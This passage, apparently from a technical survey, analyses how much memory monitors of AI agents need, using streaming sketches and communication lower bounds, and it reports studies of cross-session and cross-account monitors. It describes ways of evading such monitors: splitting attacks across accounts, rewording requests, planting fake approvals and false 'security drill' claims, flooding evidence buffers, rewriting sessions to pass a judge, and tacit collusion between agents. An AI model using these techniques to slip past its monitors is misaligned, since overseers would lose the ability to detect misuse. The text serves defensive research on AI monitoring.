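A monitor may also have to remove a record, for example after the company publishes it. Resetting its bits to 0 could erase other records that share them. A fingerprint filter avoids this by hashing each record to one of n/ε numbers and storing these numbers in a compact table, from which the monitor can delete them. This takes about log₂(1/ε) + 1.44 bits per record, or 8.1 bits at a 1% error rate. *Fingerprint Filters Are Optimal* (Kuszmaul, Liang and Zhou, 2025) proves that no filter with deletions can use noticeably less if the error rate shrinks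 as the number of records grows. For fixed error rates such as 1%, *Beyond the Static Barrier for Ordinary Dynamic Approximate Membership* (Chen, Shen and Yu, 2026) proves that supporting deletions still takes more memory than storing a set that never changes.

Even for a set that never changes, a filter needs about n log₂(1/ε) bits, or 6.6 bits per record at a 1% false-positive rate. Kuszmaul and colleagues explain why with an example. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a list of n record numbers, chosen at random from ten billion. Each number takes 33.2 bits. If she sends a filter first, Bob can rule out about 99% of all numbers, so she can identify each record among the remaining 100 million with only 26.6 bits, which saves 6.6 bits per record. If the filter took fewer bits than it saved in total, she could send a random list in fewer bits than the list contains, which is impossible.

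### Targets that come up too often

A separate counter for each machine would reveal an agent that repeatedly guesses passwords on one of them, but counters for millions of machines take a lot of memory. Graham Cormode and S. Muthukrishnan's Count-Min sketch, from 2003, lets machines share counters. It has d rows of w counters, and each row has its own hash function. For every action, the monitor hashes the target machine with each row's function and adds 1 to the resulting counter in that row. It estimates how often a target has come up by taking the smallest of that target's d counters.

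Other targets can only increase a counter, so the estimate is never too low. After N actions, they add at most N/w on average to a target's counter in each row. With w = e/ε, this average is at most εN/e. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds e times its average with probability at most 1/e, so each counter is more than εN too high with probability at most 1/e. The estimate is more than εN too high only if the target's counter in every row is. With d = ln(1/δ) rows, this happens with probability at most δ.

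To count a million actions with an error of at most 0.1% of the total and a failure probability of 1%, the sketch needs five rows of 2,719 counters, or 34 kilobytes at 20 bits per counter. An estimate can then be up to 1,000 too high. The monitor can easily spot a machine that received 5,000 login attempts, but one that received 50 may look the same as one that received none.

The same error makes the sketch a poor choice for the payment limits discussed earlier. If a company pays out $10 million a day, an error of 0.1% is $10,000, twice the $5,000 limit per recipient. The monitor would still catch every payment that takes a recipient over the limit, but it could also block many harmless ones. Reducing the error to $500 takes about 815 kilobytes, while exact totals for a known list of a thousand recipients take about 1.6 kilobytes. The sketch is worth using only when there are far more recipients.

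### The number of different targets

A support agent that opens the same 20 customer files 25 times each makes 500 reads, and so does an agent that opens 500 files once. Only the number of different files separates them. As Ertl (2024), in *ExaLogLog*, notes, counting different items exactly takes memory proportional to their number. The standard approximate method is HyperLogLog, which uses m small registers, where m is a power of two:

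1. The monitor hashes the file's name to 64 bits.
2. The first log₂ m bits select a register.
3. The monitor counts the zeros at the start of the remaining bits and adds 1.
4. If the result is larger than the number in the register, it replaces that number.

A hash starts with three zeros one time in eight, and with ten zeros about one time in a thousand, so a register that has reached 11 has probably received about a thousand different files. One register gives a very rough estimate, but a formula combines all the registers into a much better one. Opening the same file again produces the same hash, so the registers don't change.

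HyperLogLog with m registers has a standard error of 1.04/√m, and each register takes six bits. With 1,024 registers, the sketch takes 768 bytes and has an error of about 3%. Halving the error takes four times the memory. To merge sketches from several sessions, the monitor keeps the larger number in each register, so a file that appears in two sessions counts only once. Ertl's ExaLogLog needs 43% less space for the same error, although *Arithmetic Variable LogLog* (2026) still describes HyperLogLog as the practical gold standard.

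These methods count two items as the same only if they are identical. Two wordings of the same request hash to unrelated numbers, so an attacker who words one question a hundred ways appears to ask a hundred different questions. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Statistics of Similarity Graphs in Node-Arrival Streams*, study streams in which similar items should count as repeats. They assume a function that scores the similarity of any two stored items. They weight each item by 1 divided by its total similarity to all items in the stream, including itself, so ten paraphrases of one request together count as one. If only identical items are similar, the weights add up to the ordinary count of distinct items.

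Liu and Zhang prove that any method that reads a stream of n items once needs memory proportional to n, even to estimate this sum within a constant factor. Their three-pass algorithm stores only about √n items, apart from a logarithmic factor and the dependence on the accuracy. An online monitor has only one pass, because it must decide before the next action. However, the one-pass bound is for the worst case. Earlier research concentrated on easier data in which similar items form clean groups, so that two items similar to a third are also similar to each other.

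### Turning a monitor into a message

A filter that allows a few false alarms still needs several bits per record. A monitor that may also miss some attacks can't work with far less. The proof uses a communication problem called INDEX. Alice has a string of n bits and Bob has a position i, which Alice doesn't know. She sends him one message, and he has to name the i-th bit of her string.

Suppose a monitor uses only b bits of state to watch an agent that can read any of n restricted records and then uploads a report about one of them. Alice and Bob can use this monitor to solve INDEX:

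1. Alice writes a trace in which the agent reads record j whenever the j-th bit of her string is 1.
2. She runs the monitor on the trace and sends Bob its state, which takes b bits.
3. Bob continues the run from that state with an upload of a report about record i.
4. If the monitor raises an alarm, Bob answers 1. Otherwise he answers 0.

Bob answers correctly whenever the monitor does. So the monitor's state must be at least as large as the shortest message that solves INDEX with the same error rate.

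That length follows from the same entropy argument as in the permission example, with Alice's n bits in place of the 45 possible shortcuts. If her bits are fair coin flips, Bob's position is random and he is wrong with probability p on average, then, with h(p) defined as before,

b ≥ (1 − h(p)) n.

A monitor that is wrong 10% of the time needs at least 0.53n bits, and one that is wrong 1% of the time needs at least 0.92n. A monitor that must never be wrong needs all n, because any two different sets of records that the agent might have read require different decisions about some upload. Random hash functions don't lower these bounds, because the random numbers contain no information about Alice's string, even if she and Bob share them in advance.

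The proof assumes that the upload comes after the reads and could involve any record. If only ten records are sensitive, ten bits are enough. The monitor could also look up the record in the database's own access log, but under the strict definition of state, that log counts as part of the monitor's memory.

### When a linear bound is cheap

Memory proportional to n can be small, since n bits for a million records take only 125 kilobytes. With one bit per record, the monitor makes no errors and needs about a tenth of the Bloom filter's 1.2 megabytes. The filter saves memory only when the agent reads a small share of a large collection. If the agent reads a million of 100 million records, one bit per record takes 12.5 megabytes, while the filter still takes 1.2.

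The lower bound is therefore no obstacle for a single agent, but it becomes one when a provider keeps separate state for every user. At one bit for each of a million records, 100 million users take 12.5 terabytes. If the items are arbitrary text, the monitor has no fixed list to assign bits to, but it can still use a filter. Filters that store 1,000 new items per user per day would take about 44 terabytes for these users after a year. A large provider could store this on disk, but probably not in the fast memory needed to check live requests.

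The number of items also grows quickly when an alarm depends on combinations. Suppose the agent may merge records, and an upload is harmful only if it concerns two records the agent merged earlier. A million records form about 500 billion pairs. If the agent can merge any pair, the same reduction works with one bit of Alice's string per pair. An exact record of the merges takes 62.5 gigabytes for one agent, and allowing a 10% error rate reduces this only by about half.

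### Two agents that must not share a person

Some rules forbid any overlap between two groups of people without naming anyone in advance. For example, a bank might let one agent prepare loan applications and another approve them, as long as the two never handle the same customer. The corresponding communication problem is set disjointness, in which Alice and Bob each have a set of people and must find out whether the sets have anyone in common.

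For the reduction, Alice lets the first agent handle everyone in her set while the monitor watches. She sends the monitor's state to Bob, who resumes the monitor from that state and lets the second agent handle everyone in his set. The monitor raises an alarm if and only if the sets overlap. If Bob's set contains only one person, the problem is INDEX again, so a monitor that sees the agents' actions only once needs memory proportional to n, the number of possible customers.

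Set disjointness gives a stronger result because it remains hard when Alice and Bob can talk back and forth. Lovett and Zhang (2023), in *Streaming Lower Bounds and Asymmetric Set-Disjointness*, cite the general bound for k participants, who each hold a set drawn from the same n elements. Either no two sets overlap, or exactly one element appears in all k sets and the sets otherwise don't overlap. Any protocol that distinguishes these cases with high probability must use at least on the order of n/k bits, even if every participant can see every message.

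This means that if two agents have separate monitors, the monitors must exchange a number of bits proportional to n. Rereading the logs doesn't remove the problem. When a monitor makes ℓ passes over both logs, its state crosses from one log to the other 2ℓ − 1 times, so the state must have at least on the order of n/ℓ bits.

The bound applies to overlaps as small as one customer. Larger overlaps take much less memory to catch. Suppose each agent handles 100,000 customers, and the monitor stores only those whose hash is divisible by 100. It then stores about 1,000 customers for the first agent. If 1,000 customers pass through both agents, about ten of them will be in the sample, and the chance that none are is below 0.01%. If only one customer passes through both, the monitor has a 1% chance of detecting the overlap.

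The bank can also avoid the problem by changing the rule. If the first agent may handle only even-numbered customers and the second only odd-numbered ones, they can't handle the same customer, and the monitor can check each action without any memory.

Detecting a slight similarity between two agents can be as hard as finding a single overlap. Suppose each agent uses some of n systems and avoids the rest, and the monitor must determine whether their choices agree slightly more often than they differ. *Gap-Majority Lemmas in Communication Complexity* (Sawettamalya and Yu, 2026) gives a new proof that this takes communication proportional to n when the difference between agreements and disagreements may be as small as 0.01√n, which is ten for a million systems.

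### A needle in a long stream

Overlaps become easier to detect as more participants share them. With k agents in a row, the monitor hands over its state k − 1 times. These handovers must total at least on the order of n/k bits, so the state needs only about n/k² bits. The same trade-off appears when one attacker repeatedly returns to the same target in a long stream of ordinary traffic.

Lovett and Zhang study this as the needle problem. In normal use, each of N actions has a target drawn at random from a very large set. In an attack, one target, the needle, is drawn at random beforehand, and each action independently hits it with probability p. The monitor isn't given the needle and only has to tell the two cases apart.

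A monitor can detect a repeated target in two simple ways. It can store only the latest target and wait for the same one twice in a row, which takes about 1/p² actions. Or it can store every target and look for any repeat, which takes only about 1/p actions but far more memory. The product of memory and actions is the same for both methods.

Lovett and Zhang prove that no method can do much better. If a monitor with s bits makes ℓ passes and succeeds with high probability, then

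ℓ p² s N log N = Ω(1),

which means that the left side can't fall below some positive constant. They assume that the number of possible targets is at least on the order of N², so that ordinary targets almost never repeat. Braverman, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *A New Information Complexity Measure for Multi-pass Streaming with Applications*, removed the logarithm and proved that ℓ p² s N = Ω(1) as soon as there are at least 100N possible targets. They also found a method that needs only one pass and O(1/(p²N)) bits when p is at most 1/√(N log³N). In that range, the bound and the method agree up to a constant factor.

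The proof again uses set disjointness. The needle appears about k = pN times. If we cut the stream into k equal intervals with one appearance in each, we can treat each interval as one participant. The monitor's state passes between participants about k times, and these messages must total at least on the order of N/k bits. The state therefore needs at least on the order of N/k² = 1/(p²N) bits. But in a random stream, the gaps between appearances vary widely. Lovett and Zhang handled this by proving a version of the disjointness bound for sets of different sizes.

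Suppose one action in 100,000 hits the needle, and the monitor watches a million actions, each directed at one of a trillion possible addresses. The needle comes up about ten times. Storing every address takes 5 megabytes. Comparing each address with the previous 10,000 takes 50 kilobytes and finds about one repeat on average. The best possible method needs on the order of 10,000 bits, or slightly over a kilobyte, times an unknown constant.

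The required memory quadruples if the attacker hits the target half as often in the same amount of traffic, and doubles if the attacker spreads the same ten visits over twice as much traffic. The monitor needs much more memory here than the few bits a finite-state test needed to distinguish two known flag rates, because it doesn't know which target to watch.

The lower bound holds even when the visits come at random times, so an attacker who chooses the times can only make detection harder. If the attacker visits an address exactly once every 100,000 actions, a monitor that remembers only the last 10,000 addresses would never detect the repeat. Real traffic also has popular targets that come up often for innocent reasons, and the attacker's repeated target can be hard to distinguish from them.

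### Faint correlations between actions

Sometimes no target repeats, but two things happen together slightly more often than they would by chance. In the earlier example of an assistant with two clients, the file it read and the recipient of its letter were suspicious only in combination. Dagan and Shamir (2018), in *Detecting Correlations with Little Memory and Communication*, work out how much memory a monitor needs to find such a link when it doesn't know in advance which two things are linked.

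Suppose the monitor records d facts about each session, such as whether the agent used a certain tool, and codes each as +1 or −1. Each fact is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the facts are unrelated except for one unknown pair, whose product averages ρ instead of 0. The obvious way to find that pair is to count how often each pair agrees. With 1,000 facts there are 499,500 pairs, and their counters take about 1.2 megabytes at 20 bits each. A monitor with less memory can test the pairs in batches, but it then needs more sessions.

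Dagan and Shamir prove that this method is close to the best possible for very faint correlations. Let K be the number of candidate pairs, t the number of sessions, s the memory in bits and ℓ the number of passes. For constants C and C′ that don't depend on the problem, any method that finds the correlated pair with an error probability of at most 1/3 satisfies

t s ℓ ≥ K/(C ρ² ln K),

provided that K ≥ C′ and ρ ≤ 1/(C K³ √(ln K)). The same kind of bound holds if the monitor only has to say whether any correlation exists.

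The theorem also covers groups of three or more facts whose product averages ρ while every smaller group looks random. A set of 1,000 facts contains about 166 million groups of three, and counters for them take about 415 megabytes. Counters for groups of four take about 100 gigabytes.

But the condition on ρ is severe. A set of 100 facts has 4,950 pairs, and even if C were 1, ρ would have to be below about 3 × 10⁻¹². Detecting a correlation that weak takes more than 10²³ sessions, even with unlimited memory. Dagan and Shamir relax the condition somewhat in an appendix and leave the exact range as an open question.

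The bound can't hold in this form for strong correlations, because a monitor can store whole sessions and compare them later. With 1,000 facts and ρ = 0.5, about 500 sessions are enough to find the pair reliably, and storing them takes roughly 65 kilobytes, far less than the counters for all pairs. The theorem is a good reason not to expect a compact sketch that finds every hidden combination, but it doesn't set a practical memory requirement for the correlations a monitor could realistically detect.

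### When the attacker reacts to the answers

The guarantees for sketches hold for any stream fixed before the monitor draws its random hash functions. An attacker who sees the monitor's answers can base later actions on them, which makes those actions depend on the hash functions. The proofs then no longer apply, and the sketches can fail.

The AMS sketch of Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy, for example, estimates the sum of the squared counts of all targets, which is large when a few targets receive most of the actions. The monitor assigns each target a random sign, +1 or −1, and adds that sign to a single total every time an action hits the target. The square of the total equals the sum of the squared counts on average, because the cross terms between different targets average to zero.

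Now suppose the attacker can see the estimate. After one action each on machines A and B, the estimate is 4 if their signs agree and 0 if they differ. If it is 0, the attacker can keep the total within 1 of zero by alternating between A and B. After 1,000 actions on each machine, the true value is two million, but the estimate is still 0.

Practical versions average many such totals, which makes the signs harder to exploit. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (Woodruff and Zhou, 2026) outlines an attack on these versions too. The attacker tries each of n targets and keeps only those that raise the estimate sharply. The estimate ends up on the order of n^1.5, even though the true value is at most n.

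Woodruff and Zhou also describe an attack on random sampling. Applied to payments, it works against a monitor that records a random share of them to learn the typical amount. The attacker starts with an amount in the middle of the allowed range. Whenever the monitor records a payment, the attacker makes all later ones larger, and whenever it doesn't, the attacker makes all later ones smaller. Each new payment is in the middle of the remaining range. The monitor's sample then consists of exactly the smallest payments. The attacker has to know which payments the monitor recorded, and the range must allow enough halvings. Amounts in whole cents up to $10,000 allow only about 20.

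Bloom filters have a similar weakness when they store permissions. If a filter with a 1% error rate holds the approved recipients, an attacker who tries new recipients needs about 100 attempts on average to find one that the filter wrongly accepts. The filter then accepts that recipient every time. *Bloom Filters in Adversarial Environments* (Naor and Yogev, 2014) describes a filter that uses O(n log(1/ε) + t) bits and stays secure against t adaptive queries, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. If the attacker has limited computing power, filters that save memory and stay secure are possible if and only if one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes.

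Preventing an attacker from reusing a false positive also takes memory. *A Space Lower Bound for Approximate Membership with Duplicate Insertions or Deletions* (2024) cites a lower bound for filters that allow additions and deletions and withstand an attacker who repeats false positives. Such a filter, storing n of u possible items, needs at least on the order of min(n log log u, n log n) bits. It may be simpler to check every match against the full list of approvals, or to raise an alarm after a few refused recipients.

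### What robust versions cost

If a monitor reveals nothing but "allow" until its first alarm, the attacker learns nothing about the hash functions before then, and could have chosen the whole series of actions in advance. The guarantee for fixed streams therefore covers everything up to the first alarm. If the monitor then stops the run and starts the next one with new hash functions, the attacker can't build on what the alarm revealed. This doesn't work if the monitor also shows a score, or if the attacker can measure how long each decision takes.

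A monitor that has to keep answering can limit how often its answer changes. Suppose it reports the number of different targets to within 10%. As the true number grows from one to a million, it increases by 10% about 145 times. The monitor can therefore run 145 independent sketches, report a rounded answer from one, and switch to a fresh one each time the answer has to change. At 768 bytes per sketch, this takes about 111 kilobytes.

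*Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming* (Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues, 2021) uses the term flip number, λ, for the greatest number of times the true answer can change by a given factor. It reports that general methods can make a sketch robust with about √λ times the memory. In the example, that is about 12 times the memory, or 9 kilobytes, ignoring logarithmic factors. One such method adds random noise, as in differential privacy, to hide which random choices the sketch made. Woodruff and Zhou describe methods for several common statistics that need almost no extra memory, as long as items are only added to the stream.

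Kaplan and colleagues were the first to prove that some problems require much more memory against an adaptive attacker. For every w, they constructed a problem that takes only O(log² w) space on fixed streams but at least w space when the input can depend on earlier answers. The stream first supplies a set of items and then specifies yes-or-no questions about each item, and the algorithm must estimate the share of items for which the answer is yes. A small random sample is enough if the questions are fixed in advance. But the algorithm's estimates gradually reveal which items are in the sample, and an attacker can then ask questions for which the sample is misleading.

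The flip number of this problem is O(w²), so the √λ memory overhead of the general methods is close to the best possible for a method that must work on every problem. However, the stream is on the order of w⁵ steps long. For w = 1,000, that is about 10¹⁵ steps, and no monitor is likely to watch a single agent for that long. The theorem rules out a low-memory method that works on every problem, but it doesn't imply that everyday counting needs a lot of memory.

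Deletions are a bigger practical problem, because the true answer can then go up and down without limit. The number of files currently holding customer data, for example, can rise when the agent copies one and fall when it overwrites one. Most sketches for streams with deletions are linear, meaning they store fixed weighted sums of the counts, as the AMS sketch does. Woodruff and Zhou review proofs that no linear sketch can estimate common statistics on such streams against an adaptive attacker unless its memory grows as a power of n, the number of possible items. They also present a nonlinear method for estimating the sum of squared counts that tolerates both deletions and adaptive attackers. Its memory grows only with a power of log n and of the required accuracy.

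An attacker who can read the monitor's memory and its random choices is even harder to resist. Woodruff and Zhou report that, in general, no method whose memory grows more slowly than n can estimate the size of a vector of counts against such an attacker. If the attacker has limited computing power, cryptographic methods can still protect some statistics.

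## Keeping selected evidence across sessions and accounts

Sketches can detect an item that reappears unchanged, but two parts of an attack usually share no exact text. A monitor can instead store a limited number of past fragments, such as requests or pieces of transcripts, and have a language model read them together. This takes far less memory than a full log and keeps details that a risk score loses. But the monitor has to choose the fragments before it is clear which ones will matter.

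### Grouping similar requests from many users

Brown and colleagues built such a monitor for attacks that run through many accounts. In their test attacks, a supervising model divides a hacking task among workers that each see only their own job. In one example, the workers list files, search a recording of network traffic for readable text, and extract web requests from it. The supervisor combines their answers. A standard monitor, which scores one agent's context at a time, caught these attacks a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

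The supervisor can be a weak model. Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of ten hard tasks, but it solved 36.7% when it could send disguised jobs to ten GPT-5.2 workers.

The new monitor handles each request in five steps:

1. A classifier scores how suspicious the request is.
2. An embedding model converts the request into a list of numbers, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers.
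3. The monitor compares these numbers with the center of each existing cluster, which is a group of similar requests, and assigns the request to the closest clusters.
4. If the request is suspicious, the monitor stores its text, score and session in those clusters.
5. When the highest scores in a cluster add up to enough, a second language model reads the cluster's most suspicious entries and decides whether to block the request.

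The clusters group requests regardless of account, so three mildly suspicious requests from three accounts can together trigger a review. The second model is instructed to treat similar offensive steps in several sessions as stronger evidence than repetition within one session. A sum of scores has the weaknesses described earlier, but here it only determines when a review happens. The second model then judges the stored text, so a misleading sum may cause nothing worse than an unnecessary review.

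With M clusters, the average cost of a request is roughly

C = C_score + M × C_compare + p × C_review,

where C_score covers the first two steps, C_compare is the cost of one comparison with a cluster center, and p is the share of requests that the second model reviews. For 10,000 clusters, the monitor makes 10,000 comparisons per request. Regrouping the clusters each time by comparing every pair would take about 50 million. Brown and colleagues found that about 99% of traffic had negligible extra delay.

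The memory also grows in proportion to the number of clusters. If each of 10,000 clusters stored 20 fragments of 2 kilobytes, the text would take 400 megabytes.

### What the shared evidence adds

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated data-center traffic with 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every attack conversation. In the table, an attack counts as caught if the monitor flags the campaign, which may span many conversations.

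| Harmless conversations per attack conversation | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Shared evidence | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Shared evidence, strict setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard, strict setting | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Shared evidence, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

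At the looser setting, the standard monitor had to flag about twice as many harmless conversations to catch the same share of attacks.

Detection also came earlier with shared evidence. With 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation, the measured delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. Some of this difference arises because the monitor with shared evidence caught more attacks, and missed attacks also count toward the delay.

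Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows when harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this clearly, because the comparisons at 10 and 100 harmless conversations per attack conversation use different false-alarm rates. False alarms are a more immediate problem. At 100 to 1, a rate of 1.47% produces about 1.5 false alarms for each attack conversation. If only one conversation in a million belonged to an attack, the same rate would produce almost 15,000, so a provider would have to filter its traffic heavily first.

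An earlier monitor, tested in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), also looked for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations, but it was less successful, and split-up attacks could still often get past it.

### Attackers who can see the clusters

Six testers attacked successive versions of the new monitor for two months. They could see its suspicion scores and cluster assignments, open new sessions and reset its memory. They renamed files or described the same job in different words, which spread one attack over neighboring clusters and delayed the review. Brown and colleagues responded by assigning each request to several related clusters instead of one.

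Ambiguous requests also stayed in the clusters too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and gives the second model only the most suspicious entries.

Stored text can also help an attacker. Some testers wrote fake classifier results and approvals into their requests to mislead the second model, and the monitor caught this in 528 of 644 sessions (82%). In a related trick described by Azarafrooz, the attacker adds a final session claiming that the earlier ones were an authorized security drill. The monitor can't verify this claim from the text, so it shouldn't drop the alarm.

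The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, which it wasn't designed to catch, because the testers reused similar wording even when they switched accounts. It flagged a larger share of requests when there was more related activity in other sessions. Within a single conversation, that share stopped rising after the first few thousand tokens.

Clustering depends on the requests resembling each other. If four accounts do four jobs that have little in common, their requests may end up in four clusters and never be reviewed together.

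### Fifty entries against the full log

A monitor can also collect the most suspicious messages regardless of their subject. Azarafrooz tested this with CSTM-Bench, which contains 26 attacks, each of a different type, and 28 harmless cases. Half of the harmless cases are ordinary work, and the rest only look like attacks, for example because another request for approval follows many routine approvals.

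All three readers use Claude Sonnet 4.6. The per-session judge reads each session separately and flags the case if any session breaks the agent's rules. The full-log reader gets every message in chronological order. The buffer reader gets at most 50 selected messages, with the most suspicious first.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect by having Claude Opus 4.7 rewrite each session that the per-session judge had flagged. The model had up to six attempts to get each session past the judge, and it had to preserve concrete traces such as file paths, web addresses and tool names. It succeeded with 90 of 113 sessions.

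| Reader | Original attacks caught (of 26) | Rewritten attacks caught (of 26) | Ordinary work flagged (of 14) | Attack-like harmless work flagged (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-session judge | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Full log | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| 50-entry buffer | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The longest log took up only 14.8% of the model's context window, so the full-log reader had room for every log. Azarafrooz attributes its misses to dilution, meaning that the model failed to pick out the attack among the routine messages.

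On the original attacks, the buffer missed only tacit collusion, in which several agents coordinate without any single message revealing it. Azarafrooz argues that no selection of user messages can recover this signal, because it lies in the relationship between the agents. After the rewriting, no reader caught tacit collusion. The buffer also missed six other attacks, including one that the full-log reader caught, in which the attacker switches identities between sessions.

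### Where the buffer's lead comes from

After the rewriting, there were 12 attacks in which the judge flagged no session. Catching these requires combining fragments that look harmless, and the buffer caught six of them while the full log caught five. In the other 14 attacks, the judge still flagged at least one session, and the buffer caught 13 while the full log caught eight. Most of the buffer's lead therefore comes from keeping visible evidence from getting lost in routine work. The results are weak evidence on whether the buffer is better at combining harmless-looking fragments.

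The attack cases were also too short to fill the buffer. Each has between 22 and 40 messages, and the buffer can hold 50. The lead must come from leaving out unsuspicious messages, from the order of the remaining ones, or from the different instructions that the buffer reader received. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the instructions as an open question.

The numbers are also small. On the rewritten attacks, the buffer and the full log led to different verdicts on eight cases, and the buffer's verdict was right in seven. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time. Azarafrooz, the benchmark's only author, advises treating all the results as directional. The cases are synthetic, the judge, readers and rewriter are all Claude models, and nobody optimized the prompts.

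### How a message gets into the buffer

Azarafrooz's selection rule doesn't ask a language model about each message. Before the run, a model writes example messages that comply with the agent's rules. The program embeds them and fits a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. It then scores each incoming message x by its distance from ordinary work:

s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

A message enters the buffer if s(x) is above a threshold τ, and its weight is the excess, s(x) − τ. The threshold is set so that 90% of the compliant examples score below it. If harmless messages in real use score like those examples, about one in ten will still pass the threshold. In a stream of a million messages, that would be about 100,000 harmless ones for a buffer that holds 50, so a real deployment would depend heavily on the rule for what to keep when the buffer is full.

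When the buffer is full, the program merges the two entries i and j with the smallest value of

‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖² / (wᵢ + wⱼ),

where e is an entry's embedding and w its weight. The reader afterward sees only the text of the heavier entry. Exact copies merge first because their distance is zero, which is sensible. But dividing by the weights has a strange effect. Suppose two pairs are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 0.2, and their total weights are 20 and 2. Their values are 0.01 and 0.1, so the program merges the more suspicious pair and hides one of its two texts. The experiment couldn't reveal whether this matters, since the buffer never filled up.

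The buffer also lists messages by weight instead of time. A reader that sees "upload `report.txt`" before "read `customers.csv`" can't tell which happened first unless the order is clear from the messages themselves. Adding a timestamp to each entry would fix this with little overhead.

Reordering the buffer also adds computation, because a language model can reuse earlier work on a prompt as long as the beginning stays the same. On average, only 44% of the buffer's ordered list stayed reusable from one check to the next.

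### Fragments that look harmless on arrival

In the customer-file example, reading `customers.csv` and uploading a file look more suspicious than copying or renaming one. A monitor that stores only the suspicious steps keeps the read and the upload in both trace A and trace C. It discards the copy, the only step that differs between the traces, so no language model can tell them apart afterward.

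The same problem occurs across accounts. Suppose an attack has five fragments, a reader needs at least two of them to recognize it, and the monitor decides independently whether to store each one. If the fragments look exactly like ordinary traffic and the monitor stores 1% of that traffic, the chance of keeping two or more is about 0.1%. The chance rises to 26% if each fragment looks suspicious enough to have a 20% chance of being stored, and to 81% if each has a 50% chance. Selection by suspicion therefore works only for attacks whose fragments each look at least a little suspicious.

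Azarafrooz suggests treating the choice of which entries to keep as a bet on future messages. A learning rule would adjust the weights of the stored entries according to how useful they proved, and its average performance would approach that of the best fixed weighting. But the rule learns only from entries in the buffer, so it gets no feedback about a discarded fragment that would have completed an attack.

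An attacker can also deliberately push evidence out of the buffer. In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) tested a buffer, modeled on Azarafrooz's, that keeps the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of harmful capabilities. They copied the messages from one attack session up to 25 times and measured how many of 100 attacks the monitor caught.

| Copies of one session | Attacks caught with the 20-entry buffer |
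|---|---|
| 1 | 59% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 15 | 71% |
| 20 | 44% |
| 25 | 43% |

The sharp drop at 20 copies makes sense because 20 copies of one high-scoring message can fill the whole buffer. Removing duplicates, as Brown and colleagues do, would stop this version of the attack, but an attacker could respond by rewording each copy. By contrast, Isak and Dressman found that adding harmless sessions hardly changed the performance of any of their detectors.

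The lower bounds for sketches imply that a small store cannot keep every fragment an attacker might later need, so the monitor must choose which ones to keep. A designer can delay that choice or base it on something other than how suspicious each fragment looks.

### Choosing the evidence later

Liao and colleagues store all past queries and select among them only when a new query arrives. Their system then retrieves up to five related queries and gives the group to a guard model. The guard model can therefore see an old query that looked harmless alongside a later one that reveals its purpose. However, the monitor must keep the entire store as part of its state.

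Ordinary embeddings group texts by subject, so they can miss links between queries that serve the same goal. Questions about ticket security features, home printing, photos for online listings and resale websites have different subjects, but together they may help someone sell fake concert tickets. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small embedding model on tasks split into separate queries, so that queries with the same goal would get similar embeddings.

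They tested it on reworded queries, with Llama-3.1-8B as the guard model. It recognized 49.5% of harmful queries with one retrieved query and 76.5% with five. When the researchers instead supplied five queries known to belong to the same task, it recognized 77.5%. Better retrieval would therefore have helped little in this test, and most of the remaining misses came from the guard model or the evidence itself.

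Retrieval is harder when other queries look similar. Liao and colleagues hid the parts of each task among 50,000 real user queries and found that the top result belonged to the same task in 95.7% of searches. Adding the queries of 24 other tasks reduced this to 91.0%, while adding five similar-looking queries from other tasks for each search reduced it to 77.2%. With both additions, the top result was correct in only 51.3% to 62.2% of searches for harmful tasks across the five embedding models they compared, and in 88.0% to 95.7% for benign ones. An attacker would do better to add a few similar-looking queries than many unrelated ones.

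A large provider would also need far more than 50,000 entries. At 1.5 kilobytes per embedding, a billion requests a day would add 1.5 terabytes daily, not counting the text. Retrieval can also cause false alarms if it combines unrelated questions from a harmless user into something that looks like an attack plan.

### Following shared files and servers

A monitor can also find related fragments by looking for what they have in common. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) recreates 24 reported hacking campaigns, each as a series of separate sessions. Its detector builds a graph in which each tool action is a point. It links two actions if they mention the same file path, web address, server or network address, follow each other in a session, or have similar arguments. It gives little weight to resources that appear everywhere, such as a temporary folder, so that they don't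 connect unrelated work.

This could keep the harmless-looking copy in the file theft, because both `customers.csv` and `tmp.csv` appear in it. An attacker can weaken the links by changing names and servers, but an attack often has to pass some result from one step to the next.

Mehta and colleagues tested seven classifiers on individual actions and measured their F1 scores, which combine the share of attack actions found with the share of alarms that are correct. The four that used graph neural networks scored 0.94 to 0.96, and the three conventional classifiers scored 0.88 to 0.91. Much of the information that identifies attacks may therefore lie in the individual actions instead of the links. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the harmless data, which Mehta and colleagues warn may differ from the attacks in ways they did not measure.

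The results also depend on how common attacks are. The best classifier scored 0.06 on a campaign with only 16 fragments, tested against all the harmless actions. If it found every attack action, only about 3% of its alarms were correct.

### A checklist for each user

Isak and Dressman propose storing what a user has obtained and discarding the text. Experts first list the parts each kind of attack requires. For phishing, these might be a form that captures passwords, an email template and hosting instructions. After each session, a language model checks which parts the agent's answers supplied, and the monitor ticks them off on the user's list. The monitor raises an alarm when the user has a large enough share of the parts for any one attack.

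This method stores one bit per user for each listed part, and it works like the monitors that remember only which actions have occurred. Copies and harmless sessions cannot clear a bit once it is set. In the copying experiment, the method caught between 62% and 73% of attacks, with 66% at 25 copies.

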